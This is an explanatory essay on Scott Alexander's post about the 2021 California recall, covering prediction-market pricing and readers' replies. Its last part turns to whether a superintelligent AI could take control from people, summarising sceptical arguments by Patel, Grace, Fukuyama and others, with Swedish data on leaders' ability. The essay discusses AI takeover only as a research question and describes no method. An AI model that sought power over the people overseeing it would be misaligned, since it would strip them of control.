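# "If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Governor of California?": Scott Alexander's post and the debate over intelligence and power

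## What the post argues

"If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Governor of California?" is an essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It appeared on 25 August 2021, three weeks before Californians voted on whether to remove their governor, Gavin Newsom. Alexander claims that almost anyone in the state with a little fame or money could have given themselves a 5 to 10% chance of becoming governor, and that the people who pride themselves on spotting such opportunities all missed this one. The publication date comes from the *Sam Bankman-Fried* entry in the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki, an unofficial index of the blog. It is consistent with the audio version, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) released two days later.

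### The recall and the missing Democrat

A recall election is a vote on removing an official before the term ends. In California, the same ballot chooses a successor. According to the California Secretary of State, voters in 2021 answered yes or no to removing Governor Newsom, then picked one name from a list of replacements. A majority of yes votes would remove him, and the replacement with the most votes, however few, would serve until 2 January 2023. Voters could answer either question or both, so someone who wanted to keep Newsom could still choose a fallback. Newsom could not be on the list. Other candidates had to submit 65 to 100 signatures and pay a fee of $4,194.94 by 16 July.

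Ballotpedia (2021), an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 46 replacement candidates, nine of them Democrats. None of the nine was a prominent politician, which was what the party wanted. In 2003, the only earlier time a recall of a California governor reached the ballot, the Democratic lieutenant governor, Cruz Bustamante, ran as a backup and asked voters to reject the recall but still choose him as the replacement. They removed the Democratic governor, Gray Davis, and elected the Republican Arnold Schwarzenegger. Many Democrats concluded that an appealing backup makes Democrats who dislike the governor feel safe voting for removal. By April 2021, KHSU (2021), a Californian public radio station, was calling the need to keep any credible Democrat off the replacement list "lesson number one" from that defeat.

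Alexander did not know this reasoning at first and guessed that Democrats in a safely Democratic state had not wanted to dignify the recall with a response. He added the 2003 story in a bracketed edit after commenters supplied it. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted the story, because Davis lost by about ten points and few people could have voted him out to get Bustamante. Another replied that they had considered doing roughly that. Joshua Spivak, who has written a book on recall elections, thought the party was probably right. In *How strategy of replacement candidate in recall may play out* (Spivak, 2021), he argued that critics underrated how hard it would be for Newsom to lose and a Democrat still to win the second question.

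Newsom and the party told supporters to leave that question blank, and many disliked the advice. Elaine Loh, a writer interviewed in the Los Angeles Times article *'A crazy way to run a state'* (2021), searched online for the leading Democratic candidates and chose Kevin Paffrath because she recognized no other name. She made an Instagram slideshow urging other Democrats to unite behind him. Paffrath was a 29-year-old real estate broker and investor whose YouTube channel on finance and property had more than 1.6 million subscribers, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Meet the Democrat trying to take Newsom down* (2021). Alexander writes that Paffrath once faced a disorderly-conduct charge for running through a rival YouTuber's offices dressed as a Christmas elf.

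Pollsters helped single Paffrath out. A SurveyUSA poll found 51% for removing Newsom and put Paffrath ahead of the field at 27%, but a commentary from the University of Denver's Korbel School pointed out that he was lucky to be the only Democrat on the pollster's list. The political news site IVN compared this poll with one from Emerson, which had him at 1%.

### From a 10% price to a missed chance

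Alexander bases his case on polls and prediction markets. Polls showed a roughly even split on the recall question. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Paffrath's price implied about a 10% chance that he would become governor. Alexander finds that believable because Republicans might turn out in greater numbers and pass the recall, then split their votes among several strong candidates while Democrats all settled on Paffrath, the one name they knew.

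To become governor, Paffrath needed voters to remove Newsom and also needed to finish first among the replacement candidates. If removal had a 50% chance, a 10% price means that traders gave Paffrath about a 20% chance of finishing first if Newsom was removed (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

Paffrath had spent only about $250,000, and Alexander thinks he owed his position to being available. Someone else could have filed as a Democrat, campaigned as a backup for voters who wanted to keep Newsom, and had the 10% chance instead. The argument applies to only one such person at a time, because a hundred minor celebrities filing together would have had to share the chance at a single governorship.

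Expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, explains why someone might run for governor with a 90% chance of losing. Alexander uses an example from venture capital. A startup with a 5% chance of making a billion dollars has an expected value of $50 million (0.05 × $1 billion), even though it will probably make nothing. An investor who buys many such stakes for less than their expected value should come out ahead, because the rare success covers the losses. Alexander writes that Californians have built an industry on bets like this, and that a 10% chance of governing the state was a bigger bet than any startup offered them.

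### The objections Alexander answers

Alexander spends most of the middle of the essay considering objections. One is that perhaps nobody could have known in time that the race would be close. He replies that Paffrath's price was already about 10% in July, before filing closed, although Newsom then looked stronger and the Republican radio host Larry Elder had not yet entered.

Alexander considers whether Paffrath may have been an unusually good candidate. He says Paffrath had 1.9 million YouTube subscribers, compared with 35,000 for his own blog, and found that even before the campaign people searched for Paffrath's name five to ten times as often as for his. He replies that subscribers are easy to get and that his own lack of elf incidents offsets Paffrath's other advantages. This is one of his weaker answers, as he partly admits. Patrick Kilpatrick, another Democrat on the list, seemed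 to him no worse than Paffrath but had gained far less recognition. Alexander guesses that Kilpatrick spent too little, but says he isn't sure.

One objection is that Paffrath could simply outspend his rivals. Alexander answers that California has 1.1 million millionaires, any of whom could have spent more than Paffrath's $250,000. This answer works only if spending caused Paffrath's rise, and Alexander has since become more sceptical of money in politics. In a later post, reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki, he describes a well-chosen candidate for Congress in Oregon who lost the primary by a landslide after donors spent $10 million supporting them.

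Alexander thinks the strongest objection is that a second plausible Democrat might have split the party's vote with Paffrath and let a Republican win. He replies that reporters covered Paffrath because they needed a Democrat to write about and he was the best they could find, so a more presentable Democrat would have replaced him in the coverage and perhaps beaten him easily.

A Democrat who ran also faced a real risk of angering the party. ABC7 News, in *Should a Democrat run in Newsom recall?*, quoted the Democratic strategist Katie Merrill telling would-be candidates that the second question was not "a pathway to survival and relevance", with Bustamante's later career as the warning. Alexander accepts that the party could blacklist a defector for good, but he thinks this should frighten only people who want a career in Californian politics. He thinks it also explains why the professionals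 left the opening to outsiders. He answers the complaint that the winner would serve barely a year by saying that the new governor would enter the 2022 election as the incumbent, and that even a losing campaign brings publicity.

### Bankman-Fried and the value of a long shot

The last objection is that a miserable campaign isn't worth a 10% chance. Alexander concedes this for many people, but he argues from diminishing marginal utility that it doesn't hold for everyone. Diminishing marginal utility is the tendency of each further unit of something to add less satisfaction than the one before. Haghani and White (2022), in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, explain that this makes people cautious about money, because a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. A cautious person therefore maximizes expected utility, the average satisfaction weighted by probability, rather than expected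 wealth. If satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, an investor who owns nothing except that 5% chance of a billion dollars should be willing to swap it for any sure sum above $2.5 million, a twentieth of its expected value.

Alexander's example of someone free of this pull is Sam Bankman-Fried, then the 29-year-old head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A month earlier, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the conscience of a crypto billionaire* (Zillman, 2021) had described him as a follower of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to do the most good they can, who had gone into finance to give the proceeds away. Alexander quotes a profile in which his mother, Barbara Fried, explains that a sixth Porsche adds little to five, but the last life a donor saves matters as much as the first. Alexander applies the same reasoning to power. If someone wants office for the good it can do,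 and each addition of power is worth as much to them as the last, then a one-in-ten chance of becoming governor is worth a tenth as much as being governor. Venture funds let cautious investors act as if they weren't cautious about money, and he thinks movements and ideologies ought to do something similar for power.

The example looks worse now that FTX has collapsed, in 2022, and Bankman-Fried has seven criminal convictions, according to a review in The Sydney Morning Herald (2023). Haghani and White see his indifference to risk as the best single explanation of his career. They reprint an exchange in which the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of losing it, and Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, but the chance of having anything left after ten rounds is about one in 840. Running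 for governor risks much less. A losing candidate gives up some months, some money and perhaps some reputation, but can still make other bets, so the case against Bankman-Fried's way of betting barely weakens Alexander's advice.

### Four conclusions, and what the second one covers

Alexander closes with four conclusions. The first is that Californians like to think they are very smart, but a YouTube landlord beat them all. The second is that the affair shows mixed results for intelligence as a route to power. The third is that Californians are lucky Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, isn't a Democrat, because he would have seen the opening at once, and that everyone else should reread *Zero to One*, Thiel's book on startups. The fourth is that Newsom would still most likely scrape through and the whole matter would stay hypothetical; Newsom did survive.

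Alexander relates the recall election to "fights around here" over whether people can gain power just by being intelligent and predicting things well. By "here" he means the rationalist community, a loose network of writers and readers who deliberately try to reason better. In his 2018 Slate Star Codex essay *The Craft And The Codex*, he wrote that the community began by treating rationality as a martial art, a set of skills that people could train. He calls the recall "kind of a wash" as evidence for the power of intelligence. He argues that it shows large opportunities sometimes exist before anyone notices them, which supports the case for intelligence, but that being intelligent did not help anyone notice this one.

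That verdict conflates three abilities: noticing an opening, judging its odds and acting on it. Noticing meant seeing that the ballot rules and the party's strategy had together left an opening. Judging the odds took almost no skill by July, since the price was public, so the episode hardly tests the forecasting that Alexander's readers practise. Acting meant filing, raising money, putting up with reporters and asking millions of strangers for their votes. Alexander observed only that none of the clever people he had in mind acted. He infers that they failed to notice the chance, but a person who saw it, put it at 10% and preferred a private life would look the same from outside. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that they would turn down the governorship even if it were certain.

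"Intelligence" can mean the broad ability to achieve one's goals across many kinds of situations, or a narrower skill at abstract reasoning and prediction, which is roughly what IQ tests and technical work reward. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including through other people's obedience, trust or cooperation. In the broad sense, intelligence leads to power almost by definition, at least for those who want power, and Paffrath's campaign would itself be a sign of intelligence. Whether intelligence leads to power is a question of fact only in the narrow sense, and Alexander's phrase about predicting things accurately suggests that he mostly meant that one.

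His post does not mention AI, but people now ask its title question about superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. If valuable opportunities often go unnoticed, such an AI would have many to find, but its superior reasoning would matter less if taking them depends mainly on a willingness to campaign or on name recognition.

If an unknown Democrat really had almost no chance of winning the recall, then California's smart people did not overlook an opportunity, and the recall does not show whether intelligence helps people gain power.

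## Whether the opportunity was real: the replies and the result

Alexander used a prediction market to put Paffrath's chance of winning at 10%, but some of his readers doubted that the market could measure such a small chance. Their doubts are a better reason to question the estimate than Paffrath's defeat, since a candidate with a 10% chance usually loses.

### What an 11-cent price could mean

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated that a trader certain Paffrath would lose could earn at most about $37 on PredictIt, an American prediction market. If Paffrath's contract cost 11 cents, the trader could buy the opposite contract for 89 cents and collect a dollar, a gain of 11 cents. PredictIt's 10% fee on profit would take 1.1 cents of that, and its 5% fee on withdrawals would take another 5 cents. After about a cent of tax, the trader would keep 3.9 cents on 89 cents tied up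 for months. PredictIt also limited each stake to $850, which kept the total to about $37.

By the same arithmetic, betting against Paffrath was unprofitable if his price was below about 5.6 cents, even before tax and even if he had no chance of winning. Fees alone could account for half of his 11 cents. The threshold was lower for traders who left their money on the site and bet again, because this delayed the withdrawal fee.

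Traders who thought the price too low had much more to gain. The commenter imagined someone who put Paffrath's chance at 22% and staked the full $850 on him, and estimated an average profit of $536 after fees and tax. That is too high because the calculation takes the fees out of the average profit, while PredictIt takes them only out of winnings. Correcting this gives about $290 under the same assumptions. That is still nearly eight times the $37 from betting against him, so the commenter was right that PredictIt rewarded people more for pushing long shots' prices up than for pushing them down. Alexander had noticed that the candidates' prices added up to more than 100% and attributed this to fees and other costs, but he still took Paffrath's price at face value.

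Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts from a model in which the price equals the true probability when there are no fees. A fee on winnings, which PredictIt charged, generally makes the price differ from that probability, while a trading fee charged equally to both sides does not.

Betting markets have also long shown favourite–longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes tend to return less than bets on likely ones. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, although prices became more accurate as markets approached closing.

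The size of the bias is less certain. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades on Polymarket, a large market that runs on cryptocurrency. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, but the confidence interval around that estimate includes zero. Weighting each contract equally reduced the loss to 6.3 cents. Grouping related contracts by event and weighting each event equally turned it into a gain of 4.1 cents. In politics, long shots lost money under both of the paper's main calculations.

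A loss of 19% would mean that a 10-cent contract was really worth about 8 cents. So if the ordinary bias was the only problem with Paffrath's price, Alexander's argument would be almost unaffected. To argue that Paffrath's chance was close to zero, a critic has to show that something was wrong with this particular price.

One reader, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, offered to bet against Paffrath at 12 to 1, on stakes of up to $200. Those odds break even if Paffrath had one chance in 13, or 7.7%, so the reader presumably thought the true figure was lower. Another reader objected that 12 to 1 and 10% are nearly the same. A third replied that people who offer bets look for a margin, so the offer gave only an upper limit on the first reader's estimate. A fourth thought the dispute hardly mattered, since a 5% chance of governing California would support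 Alexander's argument about as well as a 10% chance.

### Removal and first place

Paffrath's price looks stranger when compared with the recall's. Alexander relied on polls that put the chance of removal at about 50%, so a 10% chance of becoming governor required only a 20% chance of finishing first among the replacements. But another reader pointed out that Polymarket was selling the recall at 20 cents. If removal had a 20% chance, Paffrath needed a 50% chance of finishing first (0.10 ÷ 0.20).

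That was hard to believe in late August. A YouGov poll that readers discussed had Larry Elder at 23%, but 45% of respondents were undecided or planned to skip the question. Among those who named a candidate, Elder had 42%. If Paffrath had a 20% chance of beating Elder, and the governor had a 20% chance of being removed, Paffrath's chance of becoming governor was 4%.

Even 4% may be too high, because the recall was most likely to pass if Republicans voted in large numbers and Democrats stayed home, and that electorate would be the least likely to choose a Democrat. In Alexander's scenario, a Democrat could still win because Republicans would split their votes, but they were already uniting behind Elder.

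Alexander's point that the price was already about 10% in July has a similar weakness. If the price reflected a real probability, it should have risen by late August as removal became more likely, unless something else lowered it. Elder's entry might have exactly offset the rise, but that would be a coincidence. If fees were holding the price up, it would have stayed the same without one.

On 14 September 2021, 61.88% of voters chose to keep Newsom and 38.12% chose to remove him, a gap of about three million votes. Alexander had called a "razor-thin victory" for Newsom the most likely outcome, so he was right about the winner but badly misjudged the margin. On the replacement question, Elder took 48.41%, Paffrath 9.60%, and Kevin Faulconer, a Republican and former mayor of San Diego, 8.02%. Brandon Ross, a Democrat like Paffrath, took 5.33%.

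Paffrath's defeat is very weak evidence about whether he had a 10% chance. Someone who thought his true chance was equally likely to be 10% or 1% should move only from 50–50 to about 52–48 in favour of 1% after learning that he lost, because Paffrath would lose 90% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second.

The 24-point margin is better evidence, because it is far larger than one would expect in a race that was really even. Either the close polls were wrong or many voters changed their minds in the last weeks. Some probably did, since Newsom and President Biden spent the end of the campaign comparing Elder to Donald Trump, and the prospect of Governor Elder gave indifferent Democrats a reason to vote. Removal may therefore have been more likely in August than it looks now, but candidates had to decide whether to run by mid-July, when Newsom was ahead.

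The replacement vote gives Alexander's argument more support. About 12.8 million people answered the recall question, but only 7.4 million chose a replacement, leaving about 5.5 million blanks. Elder beat Paffrath by about 2.9 million votes. A Democrat who kept Paffrath's votes and won slightly more than half of the blanks would have finished first, provided that the other blanks stayed blank. Alexander had expected Democrats who ignored the party's advice to settle on Paffrath, but not all of them did, which is partly why he fell short. Even a first-place finish would have made him governor only if Newsom had lost the recall.

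### Whether a stronger Democrat would have helped the recall

Many readers defended the party's reasoning from 2003 and argued that a respectable backup candidate in 2021 would have helped the recall pass and perhaps made Elder governor.

The best answer came from a reader who looked up the 2003 exit polls. Voters removed Gray Davis by 55.4% to 44.6%, and only about 3% of voters both voted to remove him and backed Cruz Bustamante. If all of them had voted to keep Davis, he would still have lost by almost five points. Davis had an approval rating of 26%, and Bustamante was unpopular too. The two leading Republicans were well liked and together won 62% of the replacement vote. The party's "lesson number one" is therefore based on an election in which the backup candidate probably did not change the result.

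A strong Democratic replacement candidate could still have hurt the party in 2021 by making voters more willing to remove the governor. Suppose that without such a candidate, the recall has a 20% chance of passing, and a Republican has a 90% chance of winning the replacement vote if it does. The chance of a Republican governor is then 18%. If a strong Democrat raises the chance of removal to 30% and has a 40% chance of winning the replacement vote, the chance of a Republican governor is still 18% (0.3 × 0.6), and the Democrat has a 12% chance of taking office. If the candidate raises the chance of removal further, or is less likely to win the replacement vote, a Republican governor becomes more likely than if no strong Democrat had run.

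One reader thought the plan would leave California worse off, because running would give you a small chance of becoming governor but probably raise Elder's chance by more. Alexander's comparison with venture capital leaves out this risk, since a failed startup mostly loses its investors' money, while a failed candidacy may leave the whole state with a governor the candidate considers worse.

The opportunity might also have disappeared as soon as somebody took it. Another reader predicted that once one credible Democrat filed, a dozen more would ask why they shouldn't run too. Alexander expected reporters to prevent vote-splitting by uniting Democrats behind the most presentable candidate, but that would work much less well with several presentable candidates than with one.

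### Why capable people stayed out

The most common reply was that successful people did not want to be governor. One reader said that rich people, especially those with complicated technology businesses, had a lot to lose from months of hostile questions, since one careless sentence could rule out several future careers. Others answered that California has so many successful people that even if only one in a thousand were tempted, there should have been plenty of candidates. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody wanted the job, but a weaker one to the claim that very few people wanted it, could attract attention and had no political career for the party to damage. One reader guessed that perhaps a few thousand people met all three conditions.

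At least one prominent investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, put himself forward in January 2021, then said in early February that he was not running. A reader guessed that Democratic friends had talked him out of it. His case counts against Alexander's conclusion that clever Californians all failed to notice the recall. They may have noticed it and decided that running was not worth it.

The most detailed reply came from a reader who had won an election by spotting an overlooked opportunity. At a large university, he ran for a council seat in the student government to help a friend. He skipped the debate, put up no posters and asked nobody for their vote. He only wrote a short statement to go beside his name on the ballot. He aimed it at ordinary students, while his rivals listed endorsements from campus groups. More than 5,000 people voted, and he came first against an established political machine.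 The seat paid about $10,000 for a year of weekly meetings.

He regretted it. His allies had mostly lost, so he was alone on a council of 12, with colleagues who disliked him and shouted at him. He achieved little, gave the money to a coronavirus relief fund and eventually quit. He concluded that there are hundred-dollar bills lying on the ground, and that people leave them there for a reason.

His story supports half of Alexander's argument better than the recall does, because he found an overlooked chance and succeeded. It also suggests that people may overlook such chances because they know what the office is like. But it is one person's account of a small election, and he had an advantage that a candidate for governor lacks. Almost everyone who voted saw his own words next to his name, so he didn't need advertisements or press coverage to reach them.

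His year on the council also illustrates several readers' argument that a governor without allies has little power. They said that the legislature can override vetoes, officials can stall, and an outsider does not know whom to appoint or trust. One thought that office only amplifies power a person already has. A lack of allies does make the governorship less valuable, but the office would still be worth something because, as other readers pointed out, a governor can make some decisions alone. California's governor fills vacancies in the United States Senate, which was then evenly split, and Senator Dianne Feinstein was 88. If her seat had become vacant, a governor with no friends in Sacramento could have changed control of the Senate with one appointment.

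Another reader thought the skill to examine was knowing what deserved attention, rather than intelligence. Alexander had written before about smart people who missed the early rise of Bitcoin, and about how well they had foreseen COVID-19. This reader saw the same skill behind those cases and the recall. Forecasting the recall was not especially difficult, but someone first had to decide that a strange state election was worth an afternoon's thought. People who follow technology had good instincts about a virus that had shut down Wuhan, but hardly any about California's ballot rules.

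Hindsight makes that skill look easier than it is. One reader had dismissed Bitcoin as a pyramid scheme when it passed one dollar, and he worked out that he would be very rich if he had put a little money into everything he had ever called a stupid bubble. Others reminded him that exchange failures, hacks and lost passwords had wiped out many early buyers. The successes look obvious because nobody keeps a list of the odd opportunities that deserved to be ignored. Bitcoin did pay off and COVID-19 did spread, but the recall came to nothing, so it is comparable to them only if the 10% was real.

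### The search for another California

Nathan Young, who reposted Alexander's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for a post-mortem on the missed chance and proposed an organisation to look for races in which an unusual candidate had a good expected value. He wanted a candidate better than Paffrath, not necessarily an effective altruist. A later comment in the discussion argued that a million dollars for a 5% chance of the governorship would be money well spent. That is an average of $20 million per governorship won, or $100 million if the true chance was 1%. The fee calculation was a reply to this comment.

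Others in the discussion thought the movement had the wrong temperament. One commenter, who had started a run for city council but quit because of social anxiety, argued that people who spend their time managing uncertainty with forecasts tend to be bad at selling themselves to strangers. A Californian attributed 45% of their decision not to run to the same difficulty, 45% to the struggle of earning a living, and only 10% to doubt about whether the governorship was the best way to do good.

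The nearest thing to a trial of Young's proposal was Carrick Flynn's campaign in the May 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon. Flynn, an effective altruist, campaigned on preventing pandemics. A political committee funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. He won about 18% of the vote and lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who had about 37%.

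Flynn's defeat counts against the belief that money can turn an unknown into a winner, and so against Alexander's suggestion that any Californian millionaire could have outspent Paffrath. It is a poor test of the rest of his argument, because Flynn had to beat Salinas, the kind of established Democrat who was missing from the recall ballot. Alexander seems to accept how much that matters. In *The Types Of Candidate You Find In The California Gubernatorial Race*, his survey of the sixty people running in 2026, he assumes a leading Democrat will win and wonders why so many people with "no experience and no chance" bother to run. His advice in 2021 depended on the leading Democrats staying out of the race, which they almost never do.

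Alexander had used Bankman-Fried's attitude to money as a model for how people might value power, and in Oregon Bankman-Fried's money paid for an actual attempt to win some. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and prosecutors said he had made political donations with money taken from FTX's customers. His indifference to risk looked admirable while he seemed to be gambling with his own fortune, but much of the loss fell on people who had never agreed to the bet. A candidate in the recall would have done nothing so serious, and nothing dishonest, but would also have been taking a risk partly on behalf of others, because Californians would have had to live under Elder if the plan went wrong. Alexander's essay does not offer a way to count such losses, which a movement needs if it encourages its members to stop being cautious about power.

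### What happens to the "wash"

Alexander judged the episode a wash, weighing the existence of a large opportunity against clever people's failure to notice it. Both points hold only if the opportunity was real. If Paffrath's chance was close to zero, there was no large opportunity, and the people who ignored the race were right to do so.

If the chance were 4%, both points would still hold, but more weakly, since someone who cared enough about the office might still want a one-in-25 chance of governing California. The fees, the price of the recall and Elder's lead make 4% or less more believable for Paffrath than 10%. A better-known Democrat might have had a real chance at the millions of blank ballots, but none ran, so the recall cannot show how large that chance was.

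## The case that intelligence alone brings little power

People who argue about superintelligence seem to have reached Alexander's title question on their own. In two essays that mention neither his post nor the recall, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Katja Grace question how much power intelligence brings. They ask whether a machine that reasoned far better than any human could take control from people unwilling to give it up.

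### Stalin, the physicists and Richard Trevithick

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, published on 16 May, Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence broadly, as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and added that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, so he had really defined intelligence as power.

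The Stalin example is weaker than it looks, because Patel's definition describes an ability that carries over between different kinds of situations, and Stalin's career shows success mainly in one. Luck and position also helped him, and neither was part of his ability. But Patel needs only the more modest point that if "intelligent" means "able to get what it wants", then calling a machine superintelligent assumes that it could gain power but gives no reason to believe it.

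In the narrow sense, as Patel describes it, intelligence is skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. He observes that the most powerful people are not the best at this: "The physicists are not running the world." He guesses that extreme power may be less closely related to this skill than to height. AI companies are making their systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that getting better at those tasks brings much power. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that someone could build a digital mind with Trump's skills and drives, but he objects to treating that mind and a brilliant scientific one as the same thing.

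Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about how much power intelligence brings, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. He argues that power outside games comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate.

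This describes well what a president's power consists of, but it doesn't explain how one person rather than another came to hold it. Winning trust takes persuasion, judgment of character and a sense of timing, and people differ in all of these. An AI might have them too. Patel can fairly reply that nobody acquires them by learning to code, so his argument works much better against the narrow sense of intelligence than against the broad one.

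Citing the economist Garett Jones, he then says that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does. He attributes the difference to spillovers, because smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can organize projects as large as a space shuttle. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire.

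The comparison between nations is weaker evidence than the story about Trevithick. Rich countries have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores, so part of the correlation probably comes from wealth raising IQ. Trevithick's life does show that an inventor can create enormous power while having almost none himself.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, so he does not conclude that AI will be weak. He thinks such firms are a better picture of the future than a single AI that outthinks humanity. People could still lose a great deal of control in that future, through markets.

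### What people get from their society

Four years before Patel, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned a common argument for expecting AI to take over. The argument is that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate humans. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantages come mostly from other people's intelligence. Earlier people made discoveries and passed them on, and banks, telephones and the internet let him coordinate with millions of strangers.

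Grace concludes that we should not expect one machine somewhat smarter than a person to do what takes a whole society. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the famously quick mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine would also be limited by what people allowed it to do. If it cannot own property or hold office, and its owners collect the money it earns, then its brilliant work makes them richer but gives the machine no more power.

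David Chapman makes a historical version of this argument in his online book *Better without AI*. He writes that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the industrial revolution almost certainly did not follow a rise in innate intelligence.

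Chapman dates the rise of human power too late. People with stone tools had settled Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left Africa. Still, the very long delay between large brains and great power counts against the idea that intelligence produces power quickly and unaided. The delay doesn't show that intelligence is unnecessary, since chimpanzees had just as much time and accumulated almost nothing.

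Grace points out that an AI, unlike Alice, could start by learning much of what humanity knows from the internet, though perhaps not what people learn by working beside each other or by inheriting a factory. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than humans at both absorbing knowledge and coordinating, in which case her objection may make little difference to the outcome. She also allows for fields in which progress depends on the few most capable people. If no human can solve a certain kind of mathematics problem, no human society can either, so a machine slightly better than the best mathematician would surpass all of humanity in that area.

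In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls an engineer at a leading AI company who suggested that advanced AI could soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answers that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for one, unionized workers fear losing their jobs to automation, businesses don't want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many places, armed gangs make money by reselling water and will fight to keep doing so. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have no way to overcome it.

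"No way" is too strong, because some cities in poor countries have overcome the opposition and built good water systems. But a mayor who does this uses powers to tax, hire and police as well as a clever plan. A machine with only the plan would need to persuade someone with those powers to use them.

### Politicians and chief executives

Grace also uses everyday evidence to argue that intelligence alone brings little power. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and elected politicians are only slightly smarter than the people they represent.

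Swedish military records provide an unusually good way to test the claims about people. For decades the military tested nearly every young man, usually at 18, on reasoning and verbal, spatial and technical ability, and researchers can link the scores to later careers. The records cover only men in one country, but they include those who did not become successful, whom research on success often leaves out.

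*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of men born from 1951 to 1980 with records of candidates for municipal and national office. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, or roughly 10 and 13 points on an IQ test. Council members scored lower than mayors but higher than candidates who lost council elections. Grace's "slightly" may be accurate for the lower ranks, but it understates the difference for mayors and members of parliament.

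Family background does not explain most of this. Elected politicians outscored their own brothers by 70% as much as they outscored the population. But the results also support Patel's remark about physicists. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the professions Dal Bó and colleagues compared, and lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored mayors. The academics had some of the lowest scores for leadership, which army psychologists rated in an interview assessing qualities such as emotional stability and social maturity.

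Swedish parties rank their candidates, and few politicians win a seat through personal votes, so the scores partly reflect what parties look for. An election like the California recall, where candidates could get on the ballot without a party's approval, might reward ability less and fame more.

The evidence on business executives is similar. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company (one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets) scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in the psychologists' assessment of personality, and was taller than 74%. So Patel's guess about height is wrong for Swedish executives, though they are much less powerful than the rulers he had in mind.

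Adams and colleagues then estimated how much each trait contributed to becoming a chief executive. Personality had a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. On the weighted combination of these traits, the median head of a large company was in the top 5% of men, but his pay was in the top 0.1%. Such executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and 9.7 times as much after the researchers adjusted for the three traits.

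For each head of a large company, more than a hundred men in lower management jobs had a better combination of traits than the median head. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain why most of these men never reached the top, since they had chosen business careers. Readers of Alexander's post had offered it as the main reason capable Californians did not run for governor. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

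Some of Patel's readers replied with the same distinction, that power can require intelligence without going to the most intelligent people. Someone with an IQ of 70 would have almost no chance of becoming president, even though the president is never the person with the highest IQ in the country.

The scores that Adams and colleagues report make it possible to go further and compare how often men at each level of cognitive ability came to run a large company:

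| Men by cognitive score | Share of large-company chief executives | Chance of being one, relative to the average man |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 75% | 31% | 0.4 times |
| Next 13% | 31% | 2.4 times |
| Next 8% | 21% | 2.6 times |
| Top 4% | 17% | 4.3 times |

A man in the top 4% for intelligence was about ten times as likely to run a large company as a man in the lowest 75%. Yet 83% of the heads of large companies came from outside the top 4%, because far more men are outside it. Patel observes that the most powerful people are not the cleverest. That would be true even if being cleverer improved everyone's chances, so it doesn't show that intelligence contributes little to power. The table doesn't prove that intelligence caused the difference in the men's chances, since cleverer men also tend to have more education and better personality scores.

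### Top earners

A better argument for the sceptics would be that intelligence helps up to a point and then stops. This is the political writer Richard Hanania's main objection to predictions of an AI catastrophe. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, he says these predictions assume there are no seriously diminishing returns to intelligence, meaning that further gains do not become much less valuable.

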